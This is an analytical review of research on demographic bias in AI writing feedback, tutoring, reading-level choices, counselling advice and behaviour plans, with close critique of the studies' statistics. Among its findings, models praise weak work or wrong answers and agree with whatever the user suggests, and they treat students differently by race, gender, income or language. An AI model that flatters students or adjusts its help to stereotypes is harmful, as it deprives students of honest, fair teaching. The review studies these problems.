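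So models may praise weak work and miss the student's real mistake, whoever the student is. Any praise bias linked to race or gender would add to this problem. Applying the same method to essays with and without demographic labels would show whether some groups get more praise and less criticism.

*Study finds more AI praise for Black students, softer treatment of females* (del Guidice, 2026) quotes a statement to Fox News in which Tan and her co-author Lena Phalen described the feedback to English learners as intensely negative and corrective. They argued that empty praise and endless correction can both deprive students of a chance to improve. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, a nonprofit for writing teachers, told The Hechinger Report she worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

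Despite these findings, Tan and Phalen did not call for identical feedback. "Our concern is not that feedback should be standardized for every student," they told Fox News, adding that good teaching often responds to students' skills, needs and experiences. Their paper suggests that a marked pedagogy may be better than ignoring who students are, if someone chooses it openly. In *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026), Tan explains that a teacher may decide to lead with encouragement or work on grammar because she knows the student, whereas a model applies the same pattern to everyone with the same label. Word counts can't settle whether adapting to a label can ever be right, which is a separate question about fairness.

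### Names without labels

When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names, the shifts were weaker but followed some of the same patterns. Names associated with Black students increased the use of words from the Black list. Names that weren't typically White or male modestly increased the use of words from the learning disability and unmotivated lists, although no prompt mentioned a disability or motivation. But these effects were often noisy.

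In this test, unlike the main experiment, the increases with names don't follow automatically from the choice of words, because the researchers had already fixed the word lists using the labelled feedback. The increases are weak, but they are useful evidence that the lists capture something real.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why names have a much weaker effect. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary and legal advice to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They signalled the user's race with an explicit label, a first name, African American English or an earlier conversation. The signals had different effects, which the researchers attribute partly to how strongly each one indicates the group to the model and partly to other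 features of its wording.

A name that a model associates only loosely with a group can't do much to trigger stereotypes about that group. In Tonneau and colleagues' experiment, names produced almost no average difference between Black and White users, while labels and dialect often produced one. Sometimes two signals for the same group produced differences in opposite directions. The experiment didn't test teaching, so names could matter more or less in feedback on essays.

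### Gender in the prompt and in the essay

The prompt can suggest a student's gender, and so can the essay itself, for instance through its pronouns and examples. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested both kinds of cue with 600 argumentative essays and six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the explicit test, the prompt described the student as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school, with matching pronouns. In the implicit test, the prompt stayed the same, but gendered words in the essay were swapped using a list of 192 pairs. In 300 essays, male words were changed to female ones, so an essay about a boy who wants to be a "Seagoing Cowboy" became one about a girl who wants to be a "Seagoing Cowgirl". In another 300, female words were changed to male ones.

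They then used another model to turn each piece of feedback into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, so that they could calculate the distance between any two pieces. To see whether the average distance was larger than chance would produce, they shuffled the feedback between the groups 5,000 times and recalculated the average each time.

Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback in all six models, with effect sizes of 0.26 to 0.29, but the reverse change had no clear effect in any of them. The explicit descriptions shifted the feedback only in GPT-5 mini (effect size 0.20), GPT-4o mini (0.62) and a small Llama 3 model (1.19). Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no difference.

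The implicit result is hard to interpret. Feedback often repeats words from the essay, so a comment about cowgirls will differ a little from one about cowboys even if the advice is equally good. Du and colleagues argue that their shuffling accounts for quoted text, and repetition alone doesn't obviously explain why only one direction had an effect. But the two directions used different essays, so the topics may have contributed. The explicit test changed the name, the pronouns and the type of school all at once, so their effects can't be separated.

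Distance also doesn't show which student got the better feedback, so the researchers examined the wording of samples from GPT-4o mini and the small Llama model. They counted phrases that give orders, such as "you must", and phrases that leave the student a choice, such as "you could explore", which they call autonomy-supportive. John was told "You could have used" something to back up a point, while Emily was told to "Avoid overly complex sentences".

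The abstract describes this as more autonomy-supportive feedback for boys and more controlling feedback for girls, but the differences are modest. In the explicit test, GPT-4o mini used 28 autonomy-supportive expressions per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender the prompt left open. Emily's figure was closer to John's than to Alex's. These figures come from 50 samples per group, drawn from feedback where the groups had separated clearly, so the gap across all the feedback may be even smaller.

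The word lists in *Marked Pedagogies* suggest the opposite. "Consider" and "may", which leave the choice to the student, were more typical of feedback to girls, and "try" was more typical of feedback to boys. The two studies agree better on warmth, since both found that feedback to girls was more personal and emotional. In the samples from GPT-4o mini, first-person pronouns were twice as common in feedback to Emily as in feedback to John, though still rare at 0.16 per 100 words. There is therefore reasonable support for the claim that AI feedback is friendlier to girls, but not yet for the claim that it gives boys more independence.

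### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the *Marked Pedagogies* study on the leading models of late 2026. Sparks noted in June that the study left out the newest models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. She also wrote that models like the ones it tested commonly run inside school products such as MagicSchool and SchoolAI. The results could still apply to some classroom tools, but a school would have to find out which model its tool uses.

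The closest thing to a replication is *Feedback or Filtering?*, a study presented at a conference in March 2026. It used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V2 to score 652 short texts by adolescents, averaging 109 words, and explain each score. When the prompt included a profile of the writer, the explanations focused less on emotional insight and more on grammar, structure and clarity, and the scores generally rose. The people who classified the explanations didn't know which ones came from prompts with profiles, a safeguard that *Marked Pedagogies* lacked. But each profile combined race, gender identity, sexual orientation, religion and family income, with some of these details invented for the test, and the study compared prompts with profiles only to prompts without them. It shows that personal details can change which qualities a model emphasizes when it assesses writing, but not which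 groups gain or lose.

*EduFair-Bench* (2026) also compares stated identities with names, but in tutoring conversations about maths and science.

Tan and colleagues expect that larger or better-designed models won't solve the problem alone, because developers don't train them to respond fairly to different students. The gender study gives some reason to hope otherwise. A stated gender affected GPT-5 mini's feedback much less than GPT-4o mini's, and had no measurable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed their feedback when the gendered words were in the essay itself, where a school can't remove them by editing the student's profile.

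## Unequal tutoring in conversation

A comment on an essay is a single reply, but a tutor must decide how to respond at every turn, and each response affects what the student writes next. Suppose a student is asked for the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. The student adds 20% of $40 and answers $48. The tutor may notice that the student took 20% of the sale price instead of the original price, or may miss this and only ask the student to check the arithmetic.

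The tutor also decides how much of the solution to reveal. "It was $50" gives the student the answer, and "$40 is 80% of the old price" supplies the idea the student was missing. Ending a reply with "What percentage of the old price is left after the discount?" gives the student one step to work out, whereas after "Does that make sense?" the student only has to say yes. The tutor can also make the correction gently or bluntly.

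In September 2026, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL published *EduFair-Bench*, which tests whether five tutoring decisions change with a student's group: spotting the mistake, giving away the answer, breaking the problem into steps, offering a usable next step and softening the correction.

### Five tutors and one simulated student

The researchers tested GPT-5 mini and four openly available models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-R1-70B and TutorRL-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further for tutoring. They gave the open models 907 multi-step maths problems and 500 questions each in physics and chemistry. To save money, they gave GPT-5 mini only 30% of these. The science questions, such as one asking for the phase between liquid and gas, came from a multiple-choice collection. Any difference between the maths and science results may therefore come from the type of question.

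Llama 3.1 8B always played the student and was told to be struggling and unmotivated, make frequent mistakes and often ask for the answer. In the main test, the tutor received a one-sentence description of the student, such as "This is a Grade 9 immigrant student taking a mathematics class." The nine descriptions covered gender (female or male), immigration (native-born or immigrant), first language (English or another) and family income (low, middle or high). Each tutor had one conversation for each combination of question and description, for a total of about 74,000 conversations. The student model never saw the description, so its side of the conversation could change only by chance or in response to the tutor.

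Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, judged every tutor turn with a yes or no on each of the five decisions. A conversation's score is the share of turns that got a yes. Three education researchers marked 180 turns by hand, and the judge's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 for steps and next steps to 1.00 for tone, where 1 is perfect. The team had refined its marking rules on 180 turns, apparently the same ones, which would inflate these figures. Automatic marking of tutors is usually harder than these figures suggest. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya, Petukhova and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which systems chose among three categories. The best scores were 72 out of 100 on whether a tutor had identified a mistake and 58 on whether it had given useful guidance.

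Poor teaching can also get a high mark for tone. In one conversation in the *EduFair-Bench* paper, the student wrongly guesses "steam" and the tutor replies, "Exactly! You're on the right track." Both the human markers and the judge gave this full marks for tone. The measure rewards tact, but it can also reward the kind of empty praise that Tan and colleagues worried about in essay feedback.

### The measure r

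To compare two groups, the researchers took the two conversations about each question and subtracted one score from the other. Suppose a tutor breaks the problem into steps in 60% of its turns for an immigrant student and 50% for a native-born one, a difference of +0.1. Suppose four more questions give differences of +0.2, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.5. The researchers would then rank the five differences by size, ignoring the signs, from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest. The positive differences have ranks 1, 2, 4 and 5, which add up to 12, and the negative one has rank 3.

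r = (sum of positive ranks − sum of negative ranks) ÷ (sum of all these ranks)

Here r is (12 − 3) ÷ 15, or 0.6. It would be 1 if every difference favoured the immigrant student, −1 if every difference favoured the native-born one, and 0 if the two sides balanced. The researchers treat an r of 0.10 or more, in either direction, as large enough to matter in practice.

Pairs with equal scores do not affect r, so adding 195 questions on which both students got exactly the same treatment would leave it at 0.6. Because r measures how lopsided the differences are, it can be large even when a tutor treats nearly everyone alike.

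### What the benchmark found

The table gives the average size of r across the five decisions and three subjects, with plus and minus signs removed.

| Tutor | Gender | Income | First language | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.057 | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.093 | 0.078 | 0.153 | 0.056 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.179 | 0.164 |
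| GPT-5 mini | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.094 |
| All five | 0.084 | 0.102 | 0.120 | 0.097 |

The largest figure for a single subject was 0.281, for first language in physics with DeepSeek-R1-70B. Also in physics, DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 0.216 for immigration and GPT-5 mini reached 0.206 for first language. The researchers conclude from results like these that first language and immigration produce larger gaps than gender and income.

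On average, that is true only of first language. Immigration is slightly below income, and much of the effect of both first language and immigration comes from DeepSeek-R1-70B. Without that tutor, first language and income tie at 0.106, and immigration becomes the lowest at 0.081.

The researchers also conclude that more capable tutors are not reliably fairer. Llama 3.1 8B had much smaller gaps than the other tutors, and only one of its 12 averages by subject and group reached 0.10, compared with seven for Qwen2.5. But Llama 3.1 8B also played the student, so it was tutoring a copy of itself and might do worse with a different student. The results don't include scores for how well each tutor taught, so the conclusion relies on the models' size and reputation to judge their capability.

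TutorRL is a version of Qwen2.5 trained further with rewards for good tutoring, so the two models can be compared more closely. After this training, the average gap by first language was larger in all three subjects, while the average gaps by gender, income and immigration were smaller. In physics, the gap in tone fell from 0.294 to 0.163, but the gap in spotting mistakes rose from 0.150 to 0.212. The researchers describe this as redistributing bias, which fits the pattern, although the overall average gap also fell a little, from 0.113 to 0.095, and the gap in spotting mistakes in chemistry nearly halved.

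### How much could be chance

Averaging the values of r without their signs hides which group did better. For spotting mistakes, compared by first language, eight values across the five tutors and three subjects are positive and seven are negative. They average −0.02 with their signs and 0.19 without them. The paper also doesn't specify which group's score it subtracts from the other's, so even a consistent sign wouldn't show whether native English speakers got the better tutoring.

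An average of absolute values is also above zero when there is no bias at all. If a label has no effect, each difference is equally likely to favour either group, and r will land somewhat above or below zero by luck. How far depends on n, the number of pairs that aren't tied:

average size of r with no bias ≈ 0.92 ÷ √n

This comes to 0.04 for 500 untied pairs, 0.09 for 100 and 0.18 for 25. The benchmark's way of ranking ties can lower the 0.92 to about 0.8. With 100 untied pairs, a perfectly fair tutor would score close to the threshold of 0.10. Averaging over more decisions or more groups doesn't correct this, because each absolute value is inflated in the same way.

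The published tables leave out n, but we can estimate it for the number of words each tutor wrote per turn, which the researchers recorded in addition to the five decisions. Two conversations will rarely have exactly the same average, so n should be close to the number of questions. On this measure, the four open tutors averaged 0.049, compared with about 0.038 expected by chance. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.086, compared with about 0.069 expected by chance for its smaller set of questions. So the labels hardly changed how much the tutors wrote, and GPT-5 mini looks worse than the others mainly because it had fewer questions. Having fewer questions also makes its figures in the table above look worse.

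The five decisions must have produced many more ties, since a tutor that nearly always spots the mistake will get full marks in both conversations. These ties would make large values of r more likely to occur by chance. They would also explain why tone and spotting mistakes, which count only when the student has just made a mistake, account for 36 of the 56 largest values.

The printed confidence intervals are less help here than they should be, because they don't get narrower with more questions. The researchers say they calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the questions and recalculating r each time. With more questions, r should vary less between samples, so the interval should be narrower. On giving away the answer in maths, GPT-5 mini had an r of 0.110 for gender from 272 questions, with an interval from −0.034 to 0.254. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the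 same r for immigration from 907 questions, and its interval is almost the same, from −0.034 to 0.253.

The intervals instead appear to follow a fixed formula, extending on either side of r by 0.10 plus 0.4 times the size of r, up to a maximum of 0.28. An interval built this way excludes zero whenever the size of r exceeds about 0.167. The paper counts each such case as a fairness violation, and there are 56 among the 300 values in its tables, but this count only shows how many values passed a fixed cut-off. The asterisks in some of the tables mark the largest value in a group of results, not statistical significance.

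Some of the larger gaps are probably real. For DeepSeek-R1-70B in physics, the r for spotting mistakes, compared by first language, was −0.632. With 100 untied pairs, chance would practically never produce a value that far from zero. With only 20, it would do so in about one of every 80 comparisons, and the tables contain 300 comparisons.

Even if that gap is real, it's hard to say which language group was better off, because the group whose mistakes the tutor missed more often also got more help breaking problems into steps and more usable next steps. The immigration gaps for the same tutor and subject are more worrying because they all disadvantage the same group. The tutor spotted fewer of that group's mistakes, gave its students less help breaking problems into steps and fewer usable next steps, corrected them more bluntly, and gave away slightly more answers. We can't tell whether that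 group was the immigrants.

The team could estimate the role of chance by running every conversation twice with the same label and calculating r between the two runs. If these values were also around 0.10, most of the values in the table would be noise.

### Names and mistaken identities

In a second test, the tutors got only a name (Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon) and no description. The average r was 0.142 in physics and just over 0.07 in maths and chemistry. The largest gaps were often between names that differed in both gender and ethnicity. They reached 0.205 for Llama 3.1 8B in physics, although stated labels had barely affected that model. The researchers conclude that a name alone can cause substantial disparities.

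Across all tutors and subjects, the average was 0.095 for names and 0.101 for labels. For GPT-5 mini, which the paper describes as consistently less sensitive to names, the averages were 0.108 and 0.115. It would be surprising if the name "Michael" really affected the tutoring as much as an explicit statement about a student's language or income, especially since names had weaker effects than labels on essay feedback. Chance would easily produce such similar averages, because random variation doesn't depend on how strong the clue is. Because the test used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnicity, it also can't distinguish a reaction to Asian girls from a reaction to the name Ji-Yoon.

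An older study, *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (Warr, Oster and Isaac, 2024; first released in November 2023), tested ChatGPT on an educational task and did find statistically significant racial bias when the prompt implied a student's race, but not when it stated the race outright. *EduFair-Bench* summarises this finding as more authoritative feedback for students who seemed to be from minority backgrounds. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast outside education, where models could pass tests of explicit bias and still make biased associations.

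Warr and colleagues found that the bias was more likely to appear when they changed the student's details within a single chat than when they started a new one. Their version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but this finding still matters for how people test tutors. A teacher who asks about several students in the same conversation is doing much the same thing, whereas *EduFair-Bench* had only one student per conversation.

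In the third *EduFair-Bench* test, the prompts for the tutor and student models each gave the student's gender, and sometimes they conflicted, as could happen in a classroom if a school record is wrong. In 11 of the 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gender gap was larger when the prompts conflicted. In physics with GPT-5 mini, it rose from 0.165 to 0.290. The researchers conclude that contradictory information amplifies bias and that the tutor's view of the student is a major source of it.

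A simpler explanation is that the two prompts affect scores independently. Suppose that telling the tutor the student is a girl adds five points to some score, and that telling the student model it is a girl changes its writing in a way that takes five points off. When the prompts agree, the effects cancel and girls and boys get equal scores. When they disagree, the two mismatched pairings differ by ten points, although the tutor hasn't reacted to any contradiction. The count of 11 out of 15 is weak evidence in any case, since chance alone would produce a count at least that high about 6% of the time.

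### Simulated students and commercial tutors

Real children would respond to a tutor differently than simulated students do. Sparks (2025), in *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students*, reported on a study in which simulated students consistently outperformed real ones in maths and reading and made different kinds of mistakes. *EduFair-Bench* adds that the two groups differ in how long they persist and how they ask for help. It used simulated students partly to avoid giving children biased tutoring for an experiment.

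The simulation is least realistic for first language, the student trait with the largest average gap between groups. The student model wrote the same fluent, casual English whatever the tutor had been told, as in "I mean, it's not a gas, right?" A tutor that simplified its language for this student would be responding to the label rather than the writing. If a real student struggled in English, their writing would be evidence of it, and simpler language might be the right response.

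Using a model as the judge is also open to doubt. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) tested leading models on tasks from the teaching of schoolchildren and found that they agreed more with each other than with human experts. The tendencies the models shared were often negatively related to what the children learned. The *EduFair-Bench* judge was also known to sometimes give credit for a question that the tutor then answered in the same turn. *EduFair-Bench* argues that this error affects both groups equally and so can't create a gap. That holds only if tutors answer their own questions equally often for both groups, which is one of the things the benchmark is meant to test.

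An audit of a commercial tutor avoids one of these problems, because the product's own instructions and safeguards stay in place. Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran such an audit with the company Carnegie Learning in *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*. The tutor, LiveHint AI, gives students step-by-step help with problems from Carnegie Learning's maths courses, and the company can swap the language model that runs it. The researchers altered a simulated student's baseline message by adding a statement such as "I am Spanish", changing the dialect from American to Indian English, or putting in typos and slang.

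*How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025), a guest post for Digital Promise by Carnegie Learning's director of AI engineering, reports that the models reacted differently from one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, was more likely than others to switch languages, such as to Spanish for the student who mentioned being Spanish. It also added explanations and used simpler words when a message contained typos or slang. The post mentions no such shift for Indian English, but it gives no effect sizes and doesn't list the changes that made no difference, so it isn't evidence that dialect was harmless.

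These shifts are easier to interpret than an average r because they have a direction. A student who types carelessly on a phone may get an easier explanation than one who asks the same thing neatly, though careless typing is weak evidence of ability in maths. The reply in Spanish could be welcome, or it could exclude a Spanish student who wanted to practise in English. Carnegie Learning addresses this by letting the student choose the language.

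Tests of this kind are difficult for anyone outside the company to run. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), which shares three authors with the LiveHint audit, explains that an auditor can either type messages into the real product by hand, which is accurate but slow, or build a copy and send it messages automatically, which is fast but may give different results. In the paper's trial on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, messages in minority dialects of English received more low-quality answers, and typos made the problem worse.

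Not every audit in tutoring has found bias. In *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, the free tutoring charity UPchieve compared models' estimates of students' maths ability with standardised test scores across racial groups and found no statistically significant bias. However, the models gave unreliable results, reacted to small changes in the prompt and tended to agree with whatever the user suggested. UPchieve suspects that these faults could still harm Black, Indigenous and other minority students and those from low-income families, but its test did not show such harm. The charity later launched the assessments for its own students, with a process for checking them for bias.

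## Study advice, level of material and behaviour plans

Researchers have tested whether a student's demographic group changes how difficult a model makes its explanations, what it advises the student to do next and how it would respond to bad behaviour. Advice against applying to university, or a year of reading that is too easy, can do more lasting damage than a poor hint from a tutor, because the student can ask for another hint a minute later. The student may also never find out what advice or reading a classmate would have been given.

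### How hard an explanation to give

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, tested nine models in the role of a teacher who knows one fact about the student. They used 27 descriptions of the student, such as "low-income", in six categories: race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. Three more descriptions (beginner, average and expert) served as reference points.

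In one task, the model chose from three or five ready-made explanations of a subject, each at a different level. Some were news stories for English learners, and others came from *WIRED* magazine videos in which an expert explains one subject at five levels, from child to fellow expert. In the other task, the model wrote its own explanation. The main models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, and six others did only some of the experiments. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

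For the written explanations, the researchers averaged three formulas that estimate the US school grade a reader needs. One is the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula rates a text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word at grade 8. Lengthening the sentences to 20 words raises it to nearly grade 10, even if the content stays the same. Readability formulas like this one measure how hard the prose is, but not how much maths or science it contains.

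To compare groups, Weissburg and colleagues put the averages within each category on a common scale and summarised them with two measures:

z = (group's average − average across the groups) ÷ SD

Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) = average size of z, ignoring plus and minus signs

Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) = highest z − lowest z

Suppose a model picks explanations at an average level of 2.2 for low-income students, 3.0 for middle-income students and 3.2 for high-income students. The average across the groups is 2.8. If the SD of the model's individual choices is 0.8, the z values are −0.75, +0.25 and +0.5. The MAB, which reflects all three groups, is then 0.5, and the MDB, which depends only on the two extremes, is 1.25.

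Read literally, the paper's formula divides by the SD of the three group averages, which is 0.43 in this example. That gives an MAB of 0.93 and an MDB of 2.3, but both values would be the same if the gaps between the groups were a hundred times smaller, because the SD would shrink with them. The MDB could never fall below 2, even for an almost perfectly fair model. The measures are useful only with the SD of individual choices, and the paper doesn't make clear which SD the researchers used.

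Subject to that caution, MAB was highest for income, MDB was highest for income and disability, and both were lowest for sex and race. In nearly all experiments, the results for the income levels closely matched those for the beginner, average and expert levels, as if a higher income indicated greater knowledge of the subject.

The direction of the bias depended on the task. When writing explanations, all three main models followed stereotypes about disability and income, producing simpler text for disabled and low-income students. But when choosing from ready-made texts, GPT-4o picked harder ones for physically disabled and neurodivergent students than for others, and Gemini and Llama went against the stereotypes in every category. The same model could pick a harder text for a disabled student and write an easier one, so a single fixed estimate of ability probably doesn't explain both. Weissburg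 and colleagues count both directions as bias, because material that is too hard can also hold a student back.

The prompt asked the models to match the explanation to "your estimation of their abilities and experience" but gave no age, grade or past work, so they had little besides the label on which to base that estimate. A real tutor would usually know at least the student's grade.

### Gaps in school grades

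A later study, *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of the size of these gaps. In it, four models explained maths and science problems to invented students in India and the United States. Each of the 100 profiles per country combined several characteristics, such as income, disability, gender and type of college.

On problems from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o mini wrote at grade 11.2 for high-income American students and grade 10.6 for low-income ones. The level was 11.3 for students without a disability and 10.6 for students with one. All four models wrote or chose simpler material for low-income students, but not always for disabled students. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave disabled students in the Indian profiles slightly more complex explanations. Differences by race and caste were mostly not significant.

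The gap between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grades. Gupta and colleagues describe the effects as "non-additive" because combinations of characteristics produced larger gaps than any single characteristic, but additive effects would also produce this pattern.

One example shows that a text's grade level is a poor guide to its quality. Qwen 2.5 explained an electrical circuit to two students. For a wealthy student at an elite college, the text was at grade 18.7 and went straight to the calculation. For a poor, disabled student from a rural area, it was at grade 8.4 and began by defining a lamp and a capacitor. Both answers had the same length limit, so the definitions left less room for the solution. Yet both explanations make the same mistake of subtracting the lamp's voltage from the supply voltage to get the capacitor's, which doesn't work with alternating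 current. The wealthy student's explanation still reaches the right answer because it never needs that figure.

### Advice from a simulated counsellor

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, asked six models to act as a school counsellor with 15 years of experience. They wrote 900 short case descriptions covering ten kinds of decision, such as college advice, course placement and discipline. Each description appeared once with the words "a student" and 14 times with a demographic label in their place. Eight labels combined race and gender, four gave a social class or income level, and two described first-generation and immigrant students. Each version came with three multiple-choice questions, so the six models gave 243,000 answers in total.

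The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 4. For college advice, 1 meant going straight to work and 4 meant a good university. They measured bias as:

Δ = average score with the label − average score for "a student"

The table gives some of the largest effects when the vignette contained nothing about the student except the label.

| Decision | Label | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Plans after graduation | Low-income | −0.59 |
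| Plans after graduation | Affluent | +0.39 |
| College advice | Low-income | −0.42 |
| College advice | Affluent | +0.47 |
| College advice | African American, female | +0.37 |
| College advice | Asian, female | +0.36 |
| Gifted programme | Immigrant | −0.34 |

For plans after graduation, the gap between affluent and low-income students was almost a full point, about a third of the range of possible scores. Most effects were much smaller. Across all levels of detail, 111 of 756 comparisons (15%) were statistically significant.

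Some of these patterns match research on human teachers, who tend to expect less of poorer students and more of Asian students, especially in maths. The higher ratings for Black girls contrast with research in which teachers underestimated Black students. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected during training, but they didn't test this. Hispanic boys got lower ratings for extracurricular activities (−0.36) and gifted programmes (−0.28), so not every minority group benefited.

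When a vignette called the student "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged" but gave no grades, the models also gave higher ratings with nearly every demographic label than with none. For Black boys considered for a gifted programme, the rise was 0.56. White students' ratings rose too, so part of the effect may come from naming any group. Comparing Black students with White students would separate the effect of race from the effect of having a label.

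Of the models tested, GPT-5.2 had the least bias, with no significant average effect for any of the 14 labels except "working-class". Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between rich and poor students. DeepSeek Reasoner rated every racial group, including White students, higher than an unlabelled student.

### Why a label matters more when information is missing

Vague descriptions in the vignettes nearly tripled the disparities compared with specific facts. The average absolute value of Δ was 0.19 with descriptions such as "hardworking and engaged in class" and 0.07 with grades, attendance and similar facts. For labels about income and class, the average fell from 0.31 when the model had only the label to 0.08 when the vignette gave average grades and attendance.

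When a prompt describes a student only by a demographic label, the label is the only information in it that can favour one answer over another. A grade average is much stronger evidence about the individual student, and the label adds little once the prompt includes that average.

A demographic label can change a model's advice more when the rest of the prompt doesn't clearly favour one recommendation. Suppose the label halves the odds that a model recommends university. If the rest of the prompt leaves the odds even, the chance of that recommendation falls from 50% to 33%. If excellent grades have already raised the odds to 49 to 1, the chance only falls from 98% to 96%. The label halves the odds in both cases, but the bias barely shows in the model's answers when the grades are excellent. It could still matter a lot for a student on the borderline between two recommendations.

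Some of the reduction may also come from less random variation. Models probably answer more consistently when the facts point clearly to one option, which would shrink the chance differences that inflate an average of absolute values, like the one in *EduFair-Bench*.

More detailed descriptions of students did not always reduce the disparity. One question asked whether a student's problems came from a lack of effort (a low score) or from outside circumstances (a high score). When the description was vague but positive, immigrant students scored 0.25 below unlabelled students, meaning the models attributed their problems more to a lack of effort. When the description gave average grades and attendance, the bias reversed, and immigrant students scored 0.30 above unlabelled students. DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings of labelled students were also still well above those of unlabelled students (+0.29)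 when the description gave average grades and attendance. Richer descriptions are therefore a promising remedy, but they do not work for every question or model.

### Recommending a degree by a word ending

Students can easily ask for advice in English without revealing their gender. This is much harder in Italian, because nouns and adjectives usually have masculine and feminine forms. For example, an undecided student is "uno studente indeciso" if male and "una studentessa indecisa" if female.

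*Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by asking them in Italian for five suitable degree courses. The requests used masculine, feminine or gender-neutral word endings for the student and gave no information about the student's interests. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended computer engineering and economics to both the man and the woman. It also recommended medicine, communication and biotechnology to the man, and nursing, language mediation and psychology to the woman.

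The researchers scored each list by the number and rank of its courses in science, technology, engineering or maths (STEM). A STEM course earned 5 points in first place, 4 in second and so on down to 1, so a list with STEM courses in first and fourth place would score 7 out of 15. They compared groups by the average number of points by which one group's scores would have to change to match the other's.

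Masculine and feminine prompts were 1.20 points apart. Masculine prompts were 0.36 points from a prompt with no gender, and feminine prompts were 0.86 points from it, so the models' default advice was closer to what they gave men. However, the men's lists covered a narrower range of subjects, so men may also have missed suitable options.

Adding a typical male or female name increased the distance from 1.20 to 1.73 points, so the word endings alone produced about 69% of the difference seen with names. On two other measures, based on the whole range of subjects, the figures were 61% and 76%. Removing names from prompts would therefore leave much of this bias in place.

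These averages combine prompt wordings that gave very different results. The gap between masculine and feminine forms was 2.62 points with the prompt "You are a student", but only 0.50 when the student wrote "I am a student", as a real one would, and 0.57 when a parent asked about a son or daughter. Most of the overall gap therefore comes from prompts that asked the model to play a student, which are common in research but not in real requests for advice. Benedetto and colleagues tested only Italian, so the size of the effect in French or Spanish is unknown. They have not yet tested whether stating an interest, such as physics, would outweigh the word ending.

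*Where Should I Study?* (2025) put 10,800 requests for university recommendations to three open models, varying the student's nationality, economic class and gender. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for institutions in the United States or Britain. Most of the recommendations would therefore be of little use to a student who can't afford to study in those countries or can't get a visa.

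### Behaviour plans from classroom tools

Schools write a behaviour intervention plan when a student's conduct repeatedly gets in the way of learning. The plan sets out how staff should respond and what they should teach the student to do instead. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed the risks of four AI assistants for teachers and warned that the behaviour plans these assistants generate could be biased.

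Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes a test of MagicSchool's behaviour tool and a similar Gemini-based tool in Google Classroom. The researchers gave both tools the same description of a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the prompt 50 times with names typical of White Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans, each set split evenly between male and female names.

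For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement (rewarding good behaviour). For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses and reinforcement of "desired behaviors". For Kareem, it recommended defining expectations clearly and teaching him other ways to behave, but did not mention reinforcement or how to respond to aggression. Coffey (2025), in *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools*, reported that answers for Black-coded names were also shorter and less helpful overall.

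Each of these plans could pass for sensible advice on its own. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, told Education Week that he thought the plans for Black-coded names were "pretty good" when he read them one at a time. He noticed the differences only when he compared all the plans for one group with all the plans for the other (Prothero, 2025, *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*). A teacher who requests a plan for Kareem has no reason to request another for an otherwise identical student named Annie.

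Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the results, but their statements to Chalkbeat and Education Week didn't explain how they had tried. A failed repeat is weak evidence against the original finding, because 50 plans per group is a small sample. If the true rates of mentioning positive reinforcement were 80% in plans for White-coded names and 60% in plans for Black-coded names, a repeat of the same size would fail to find a statistically significant difference about four times in ten. The original finding is also hard to assess from the published examples, since a few plans don't show how often each kind of wording appeared.

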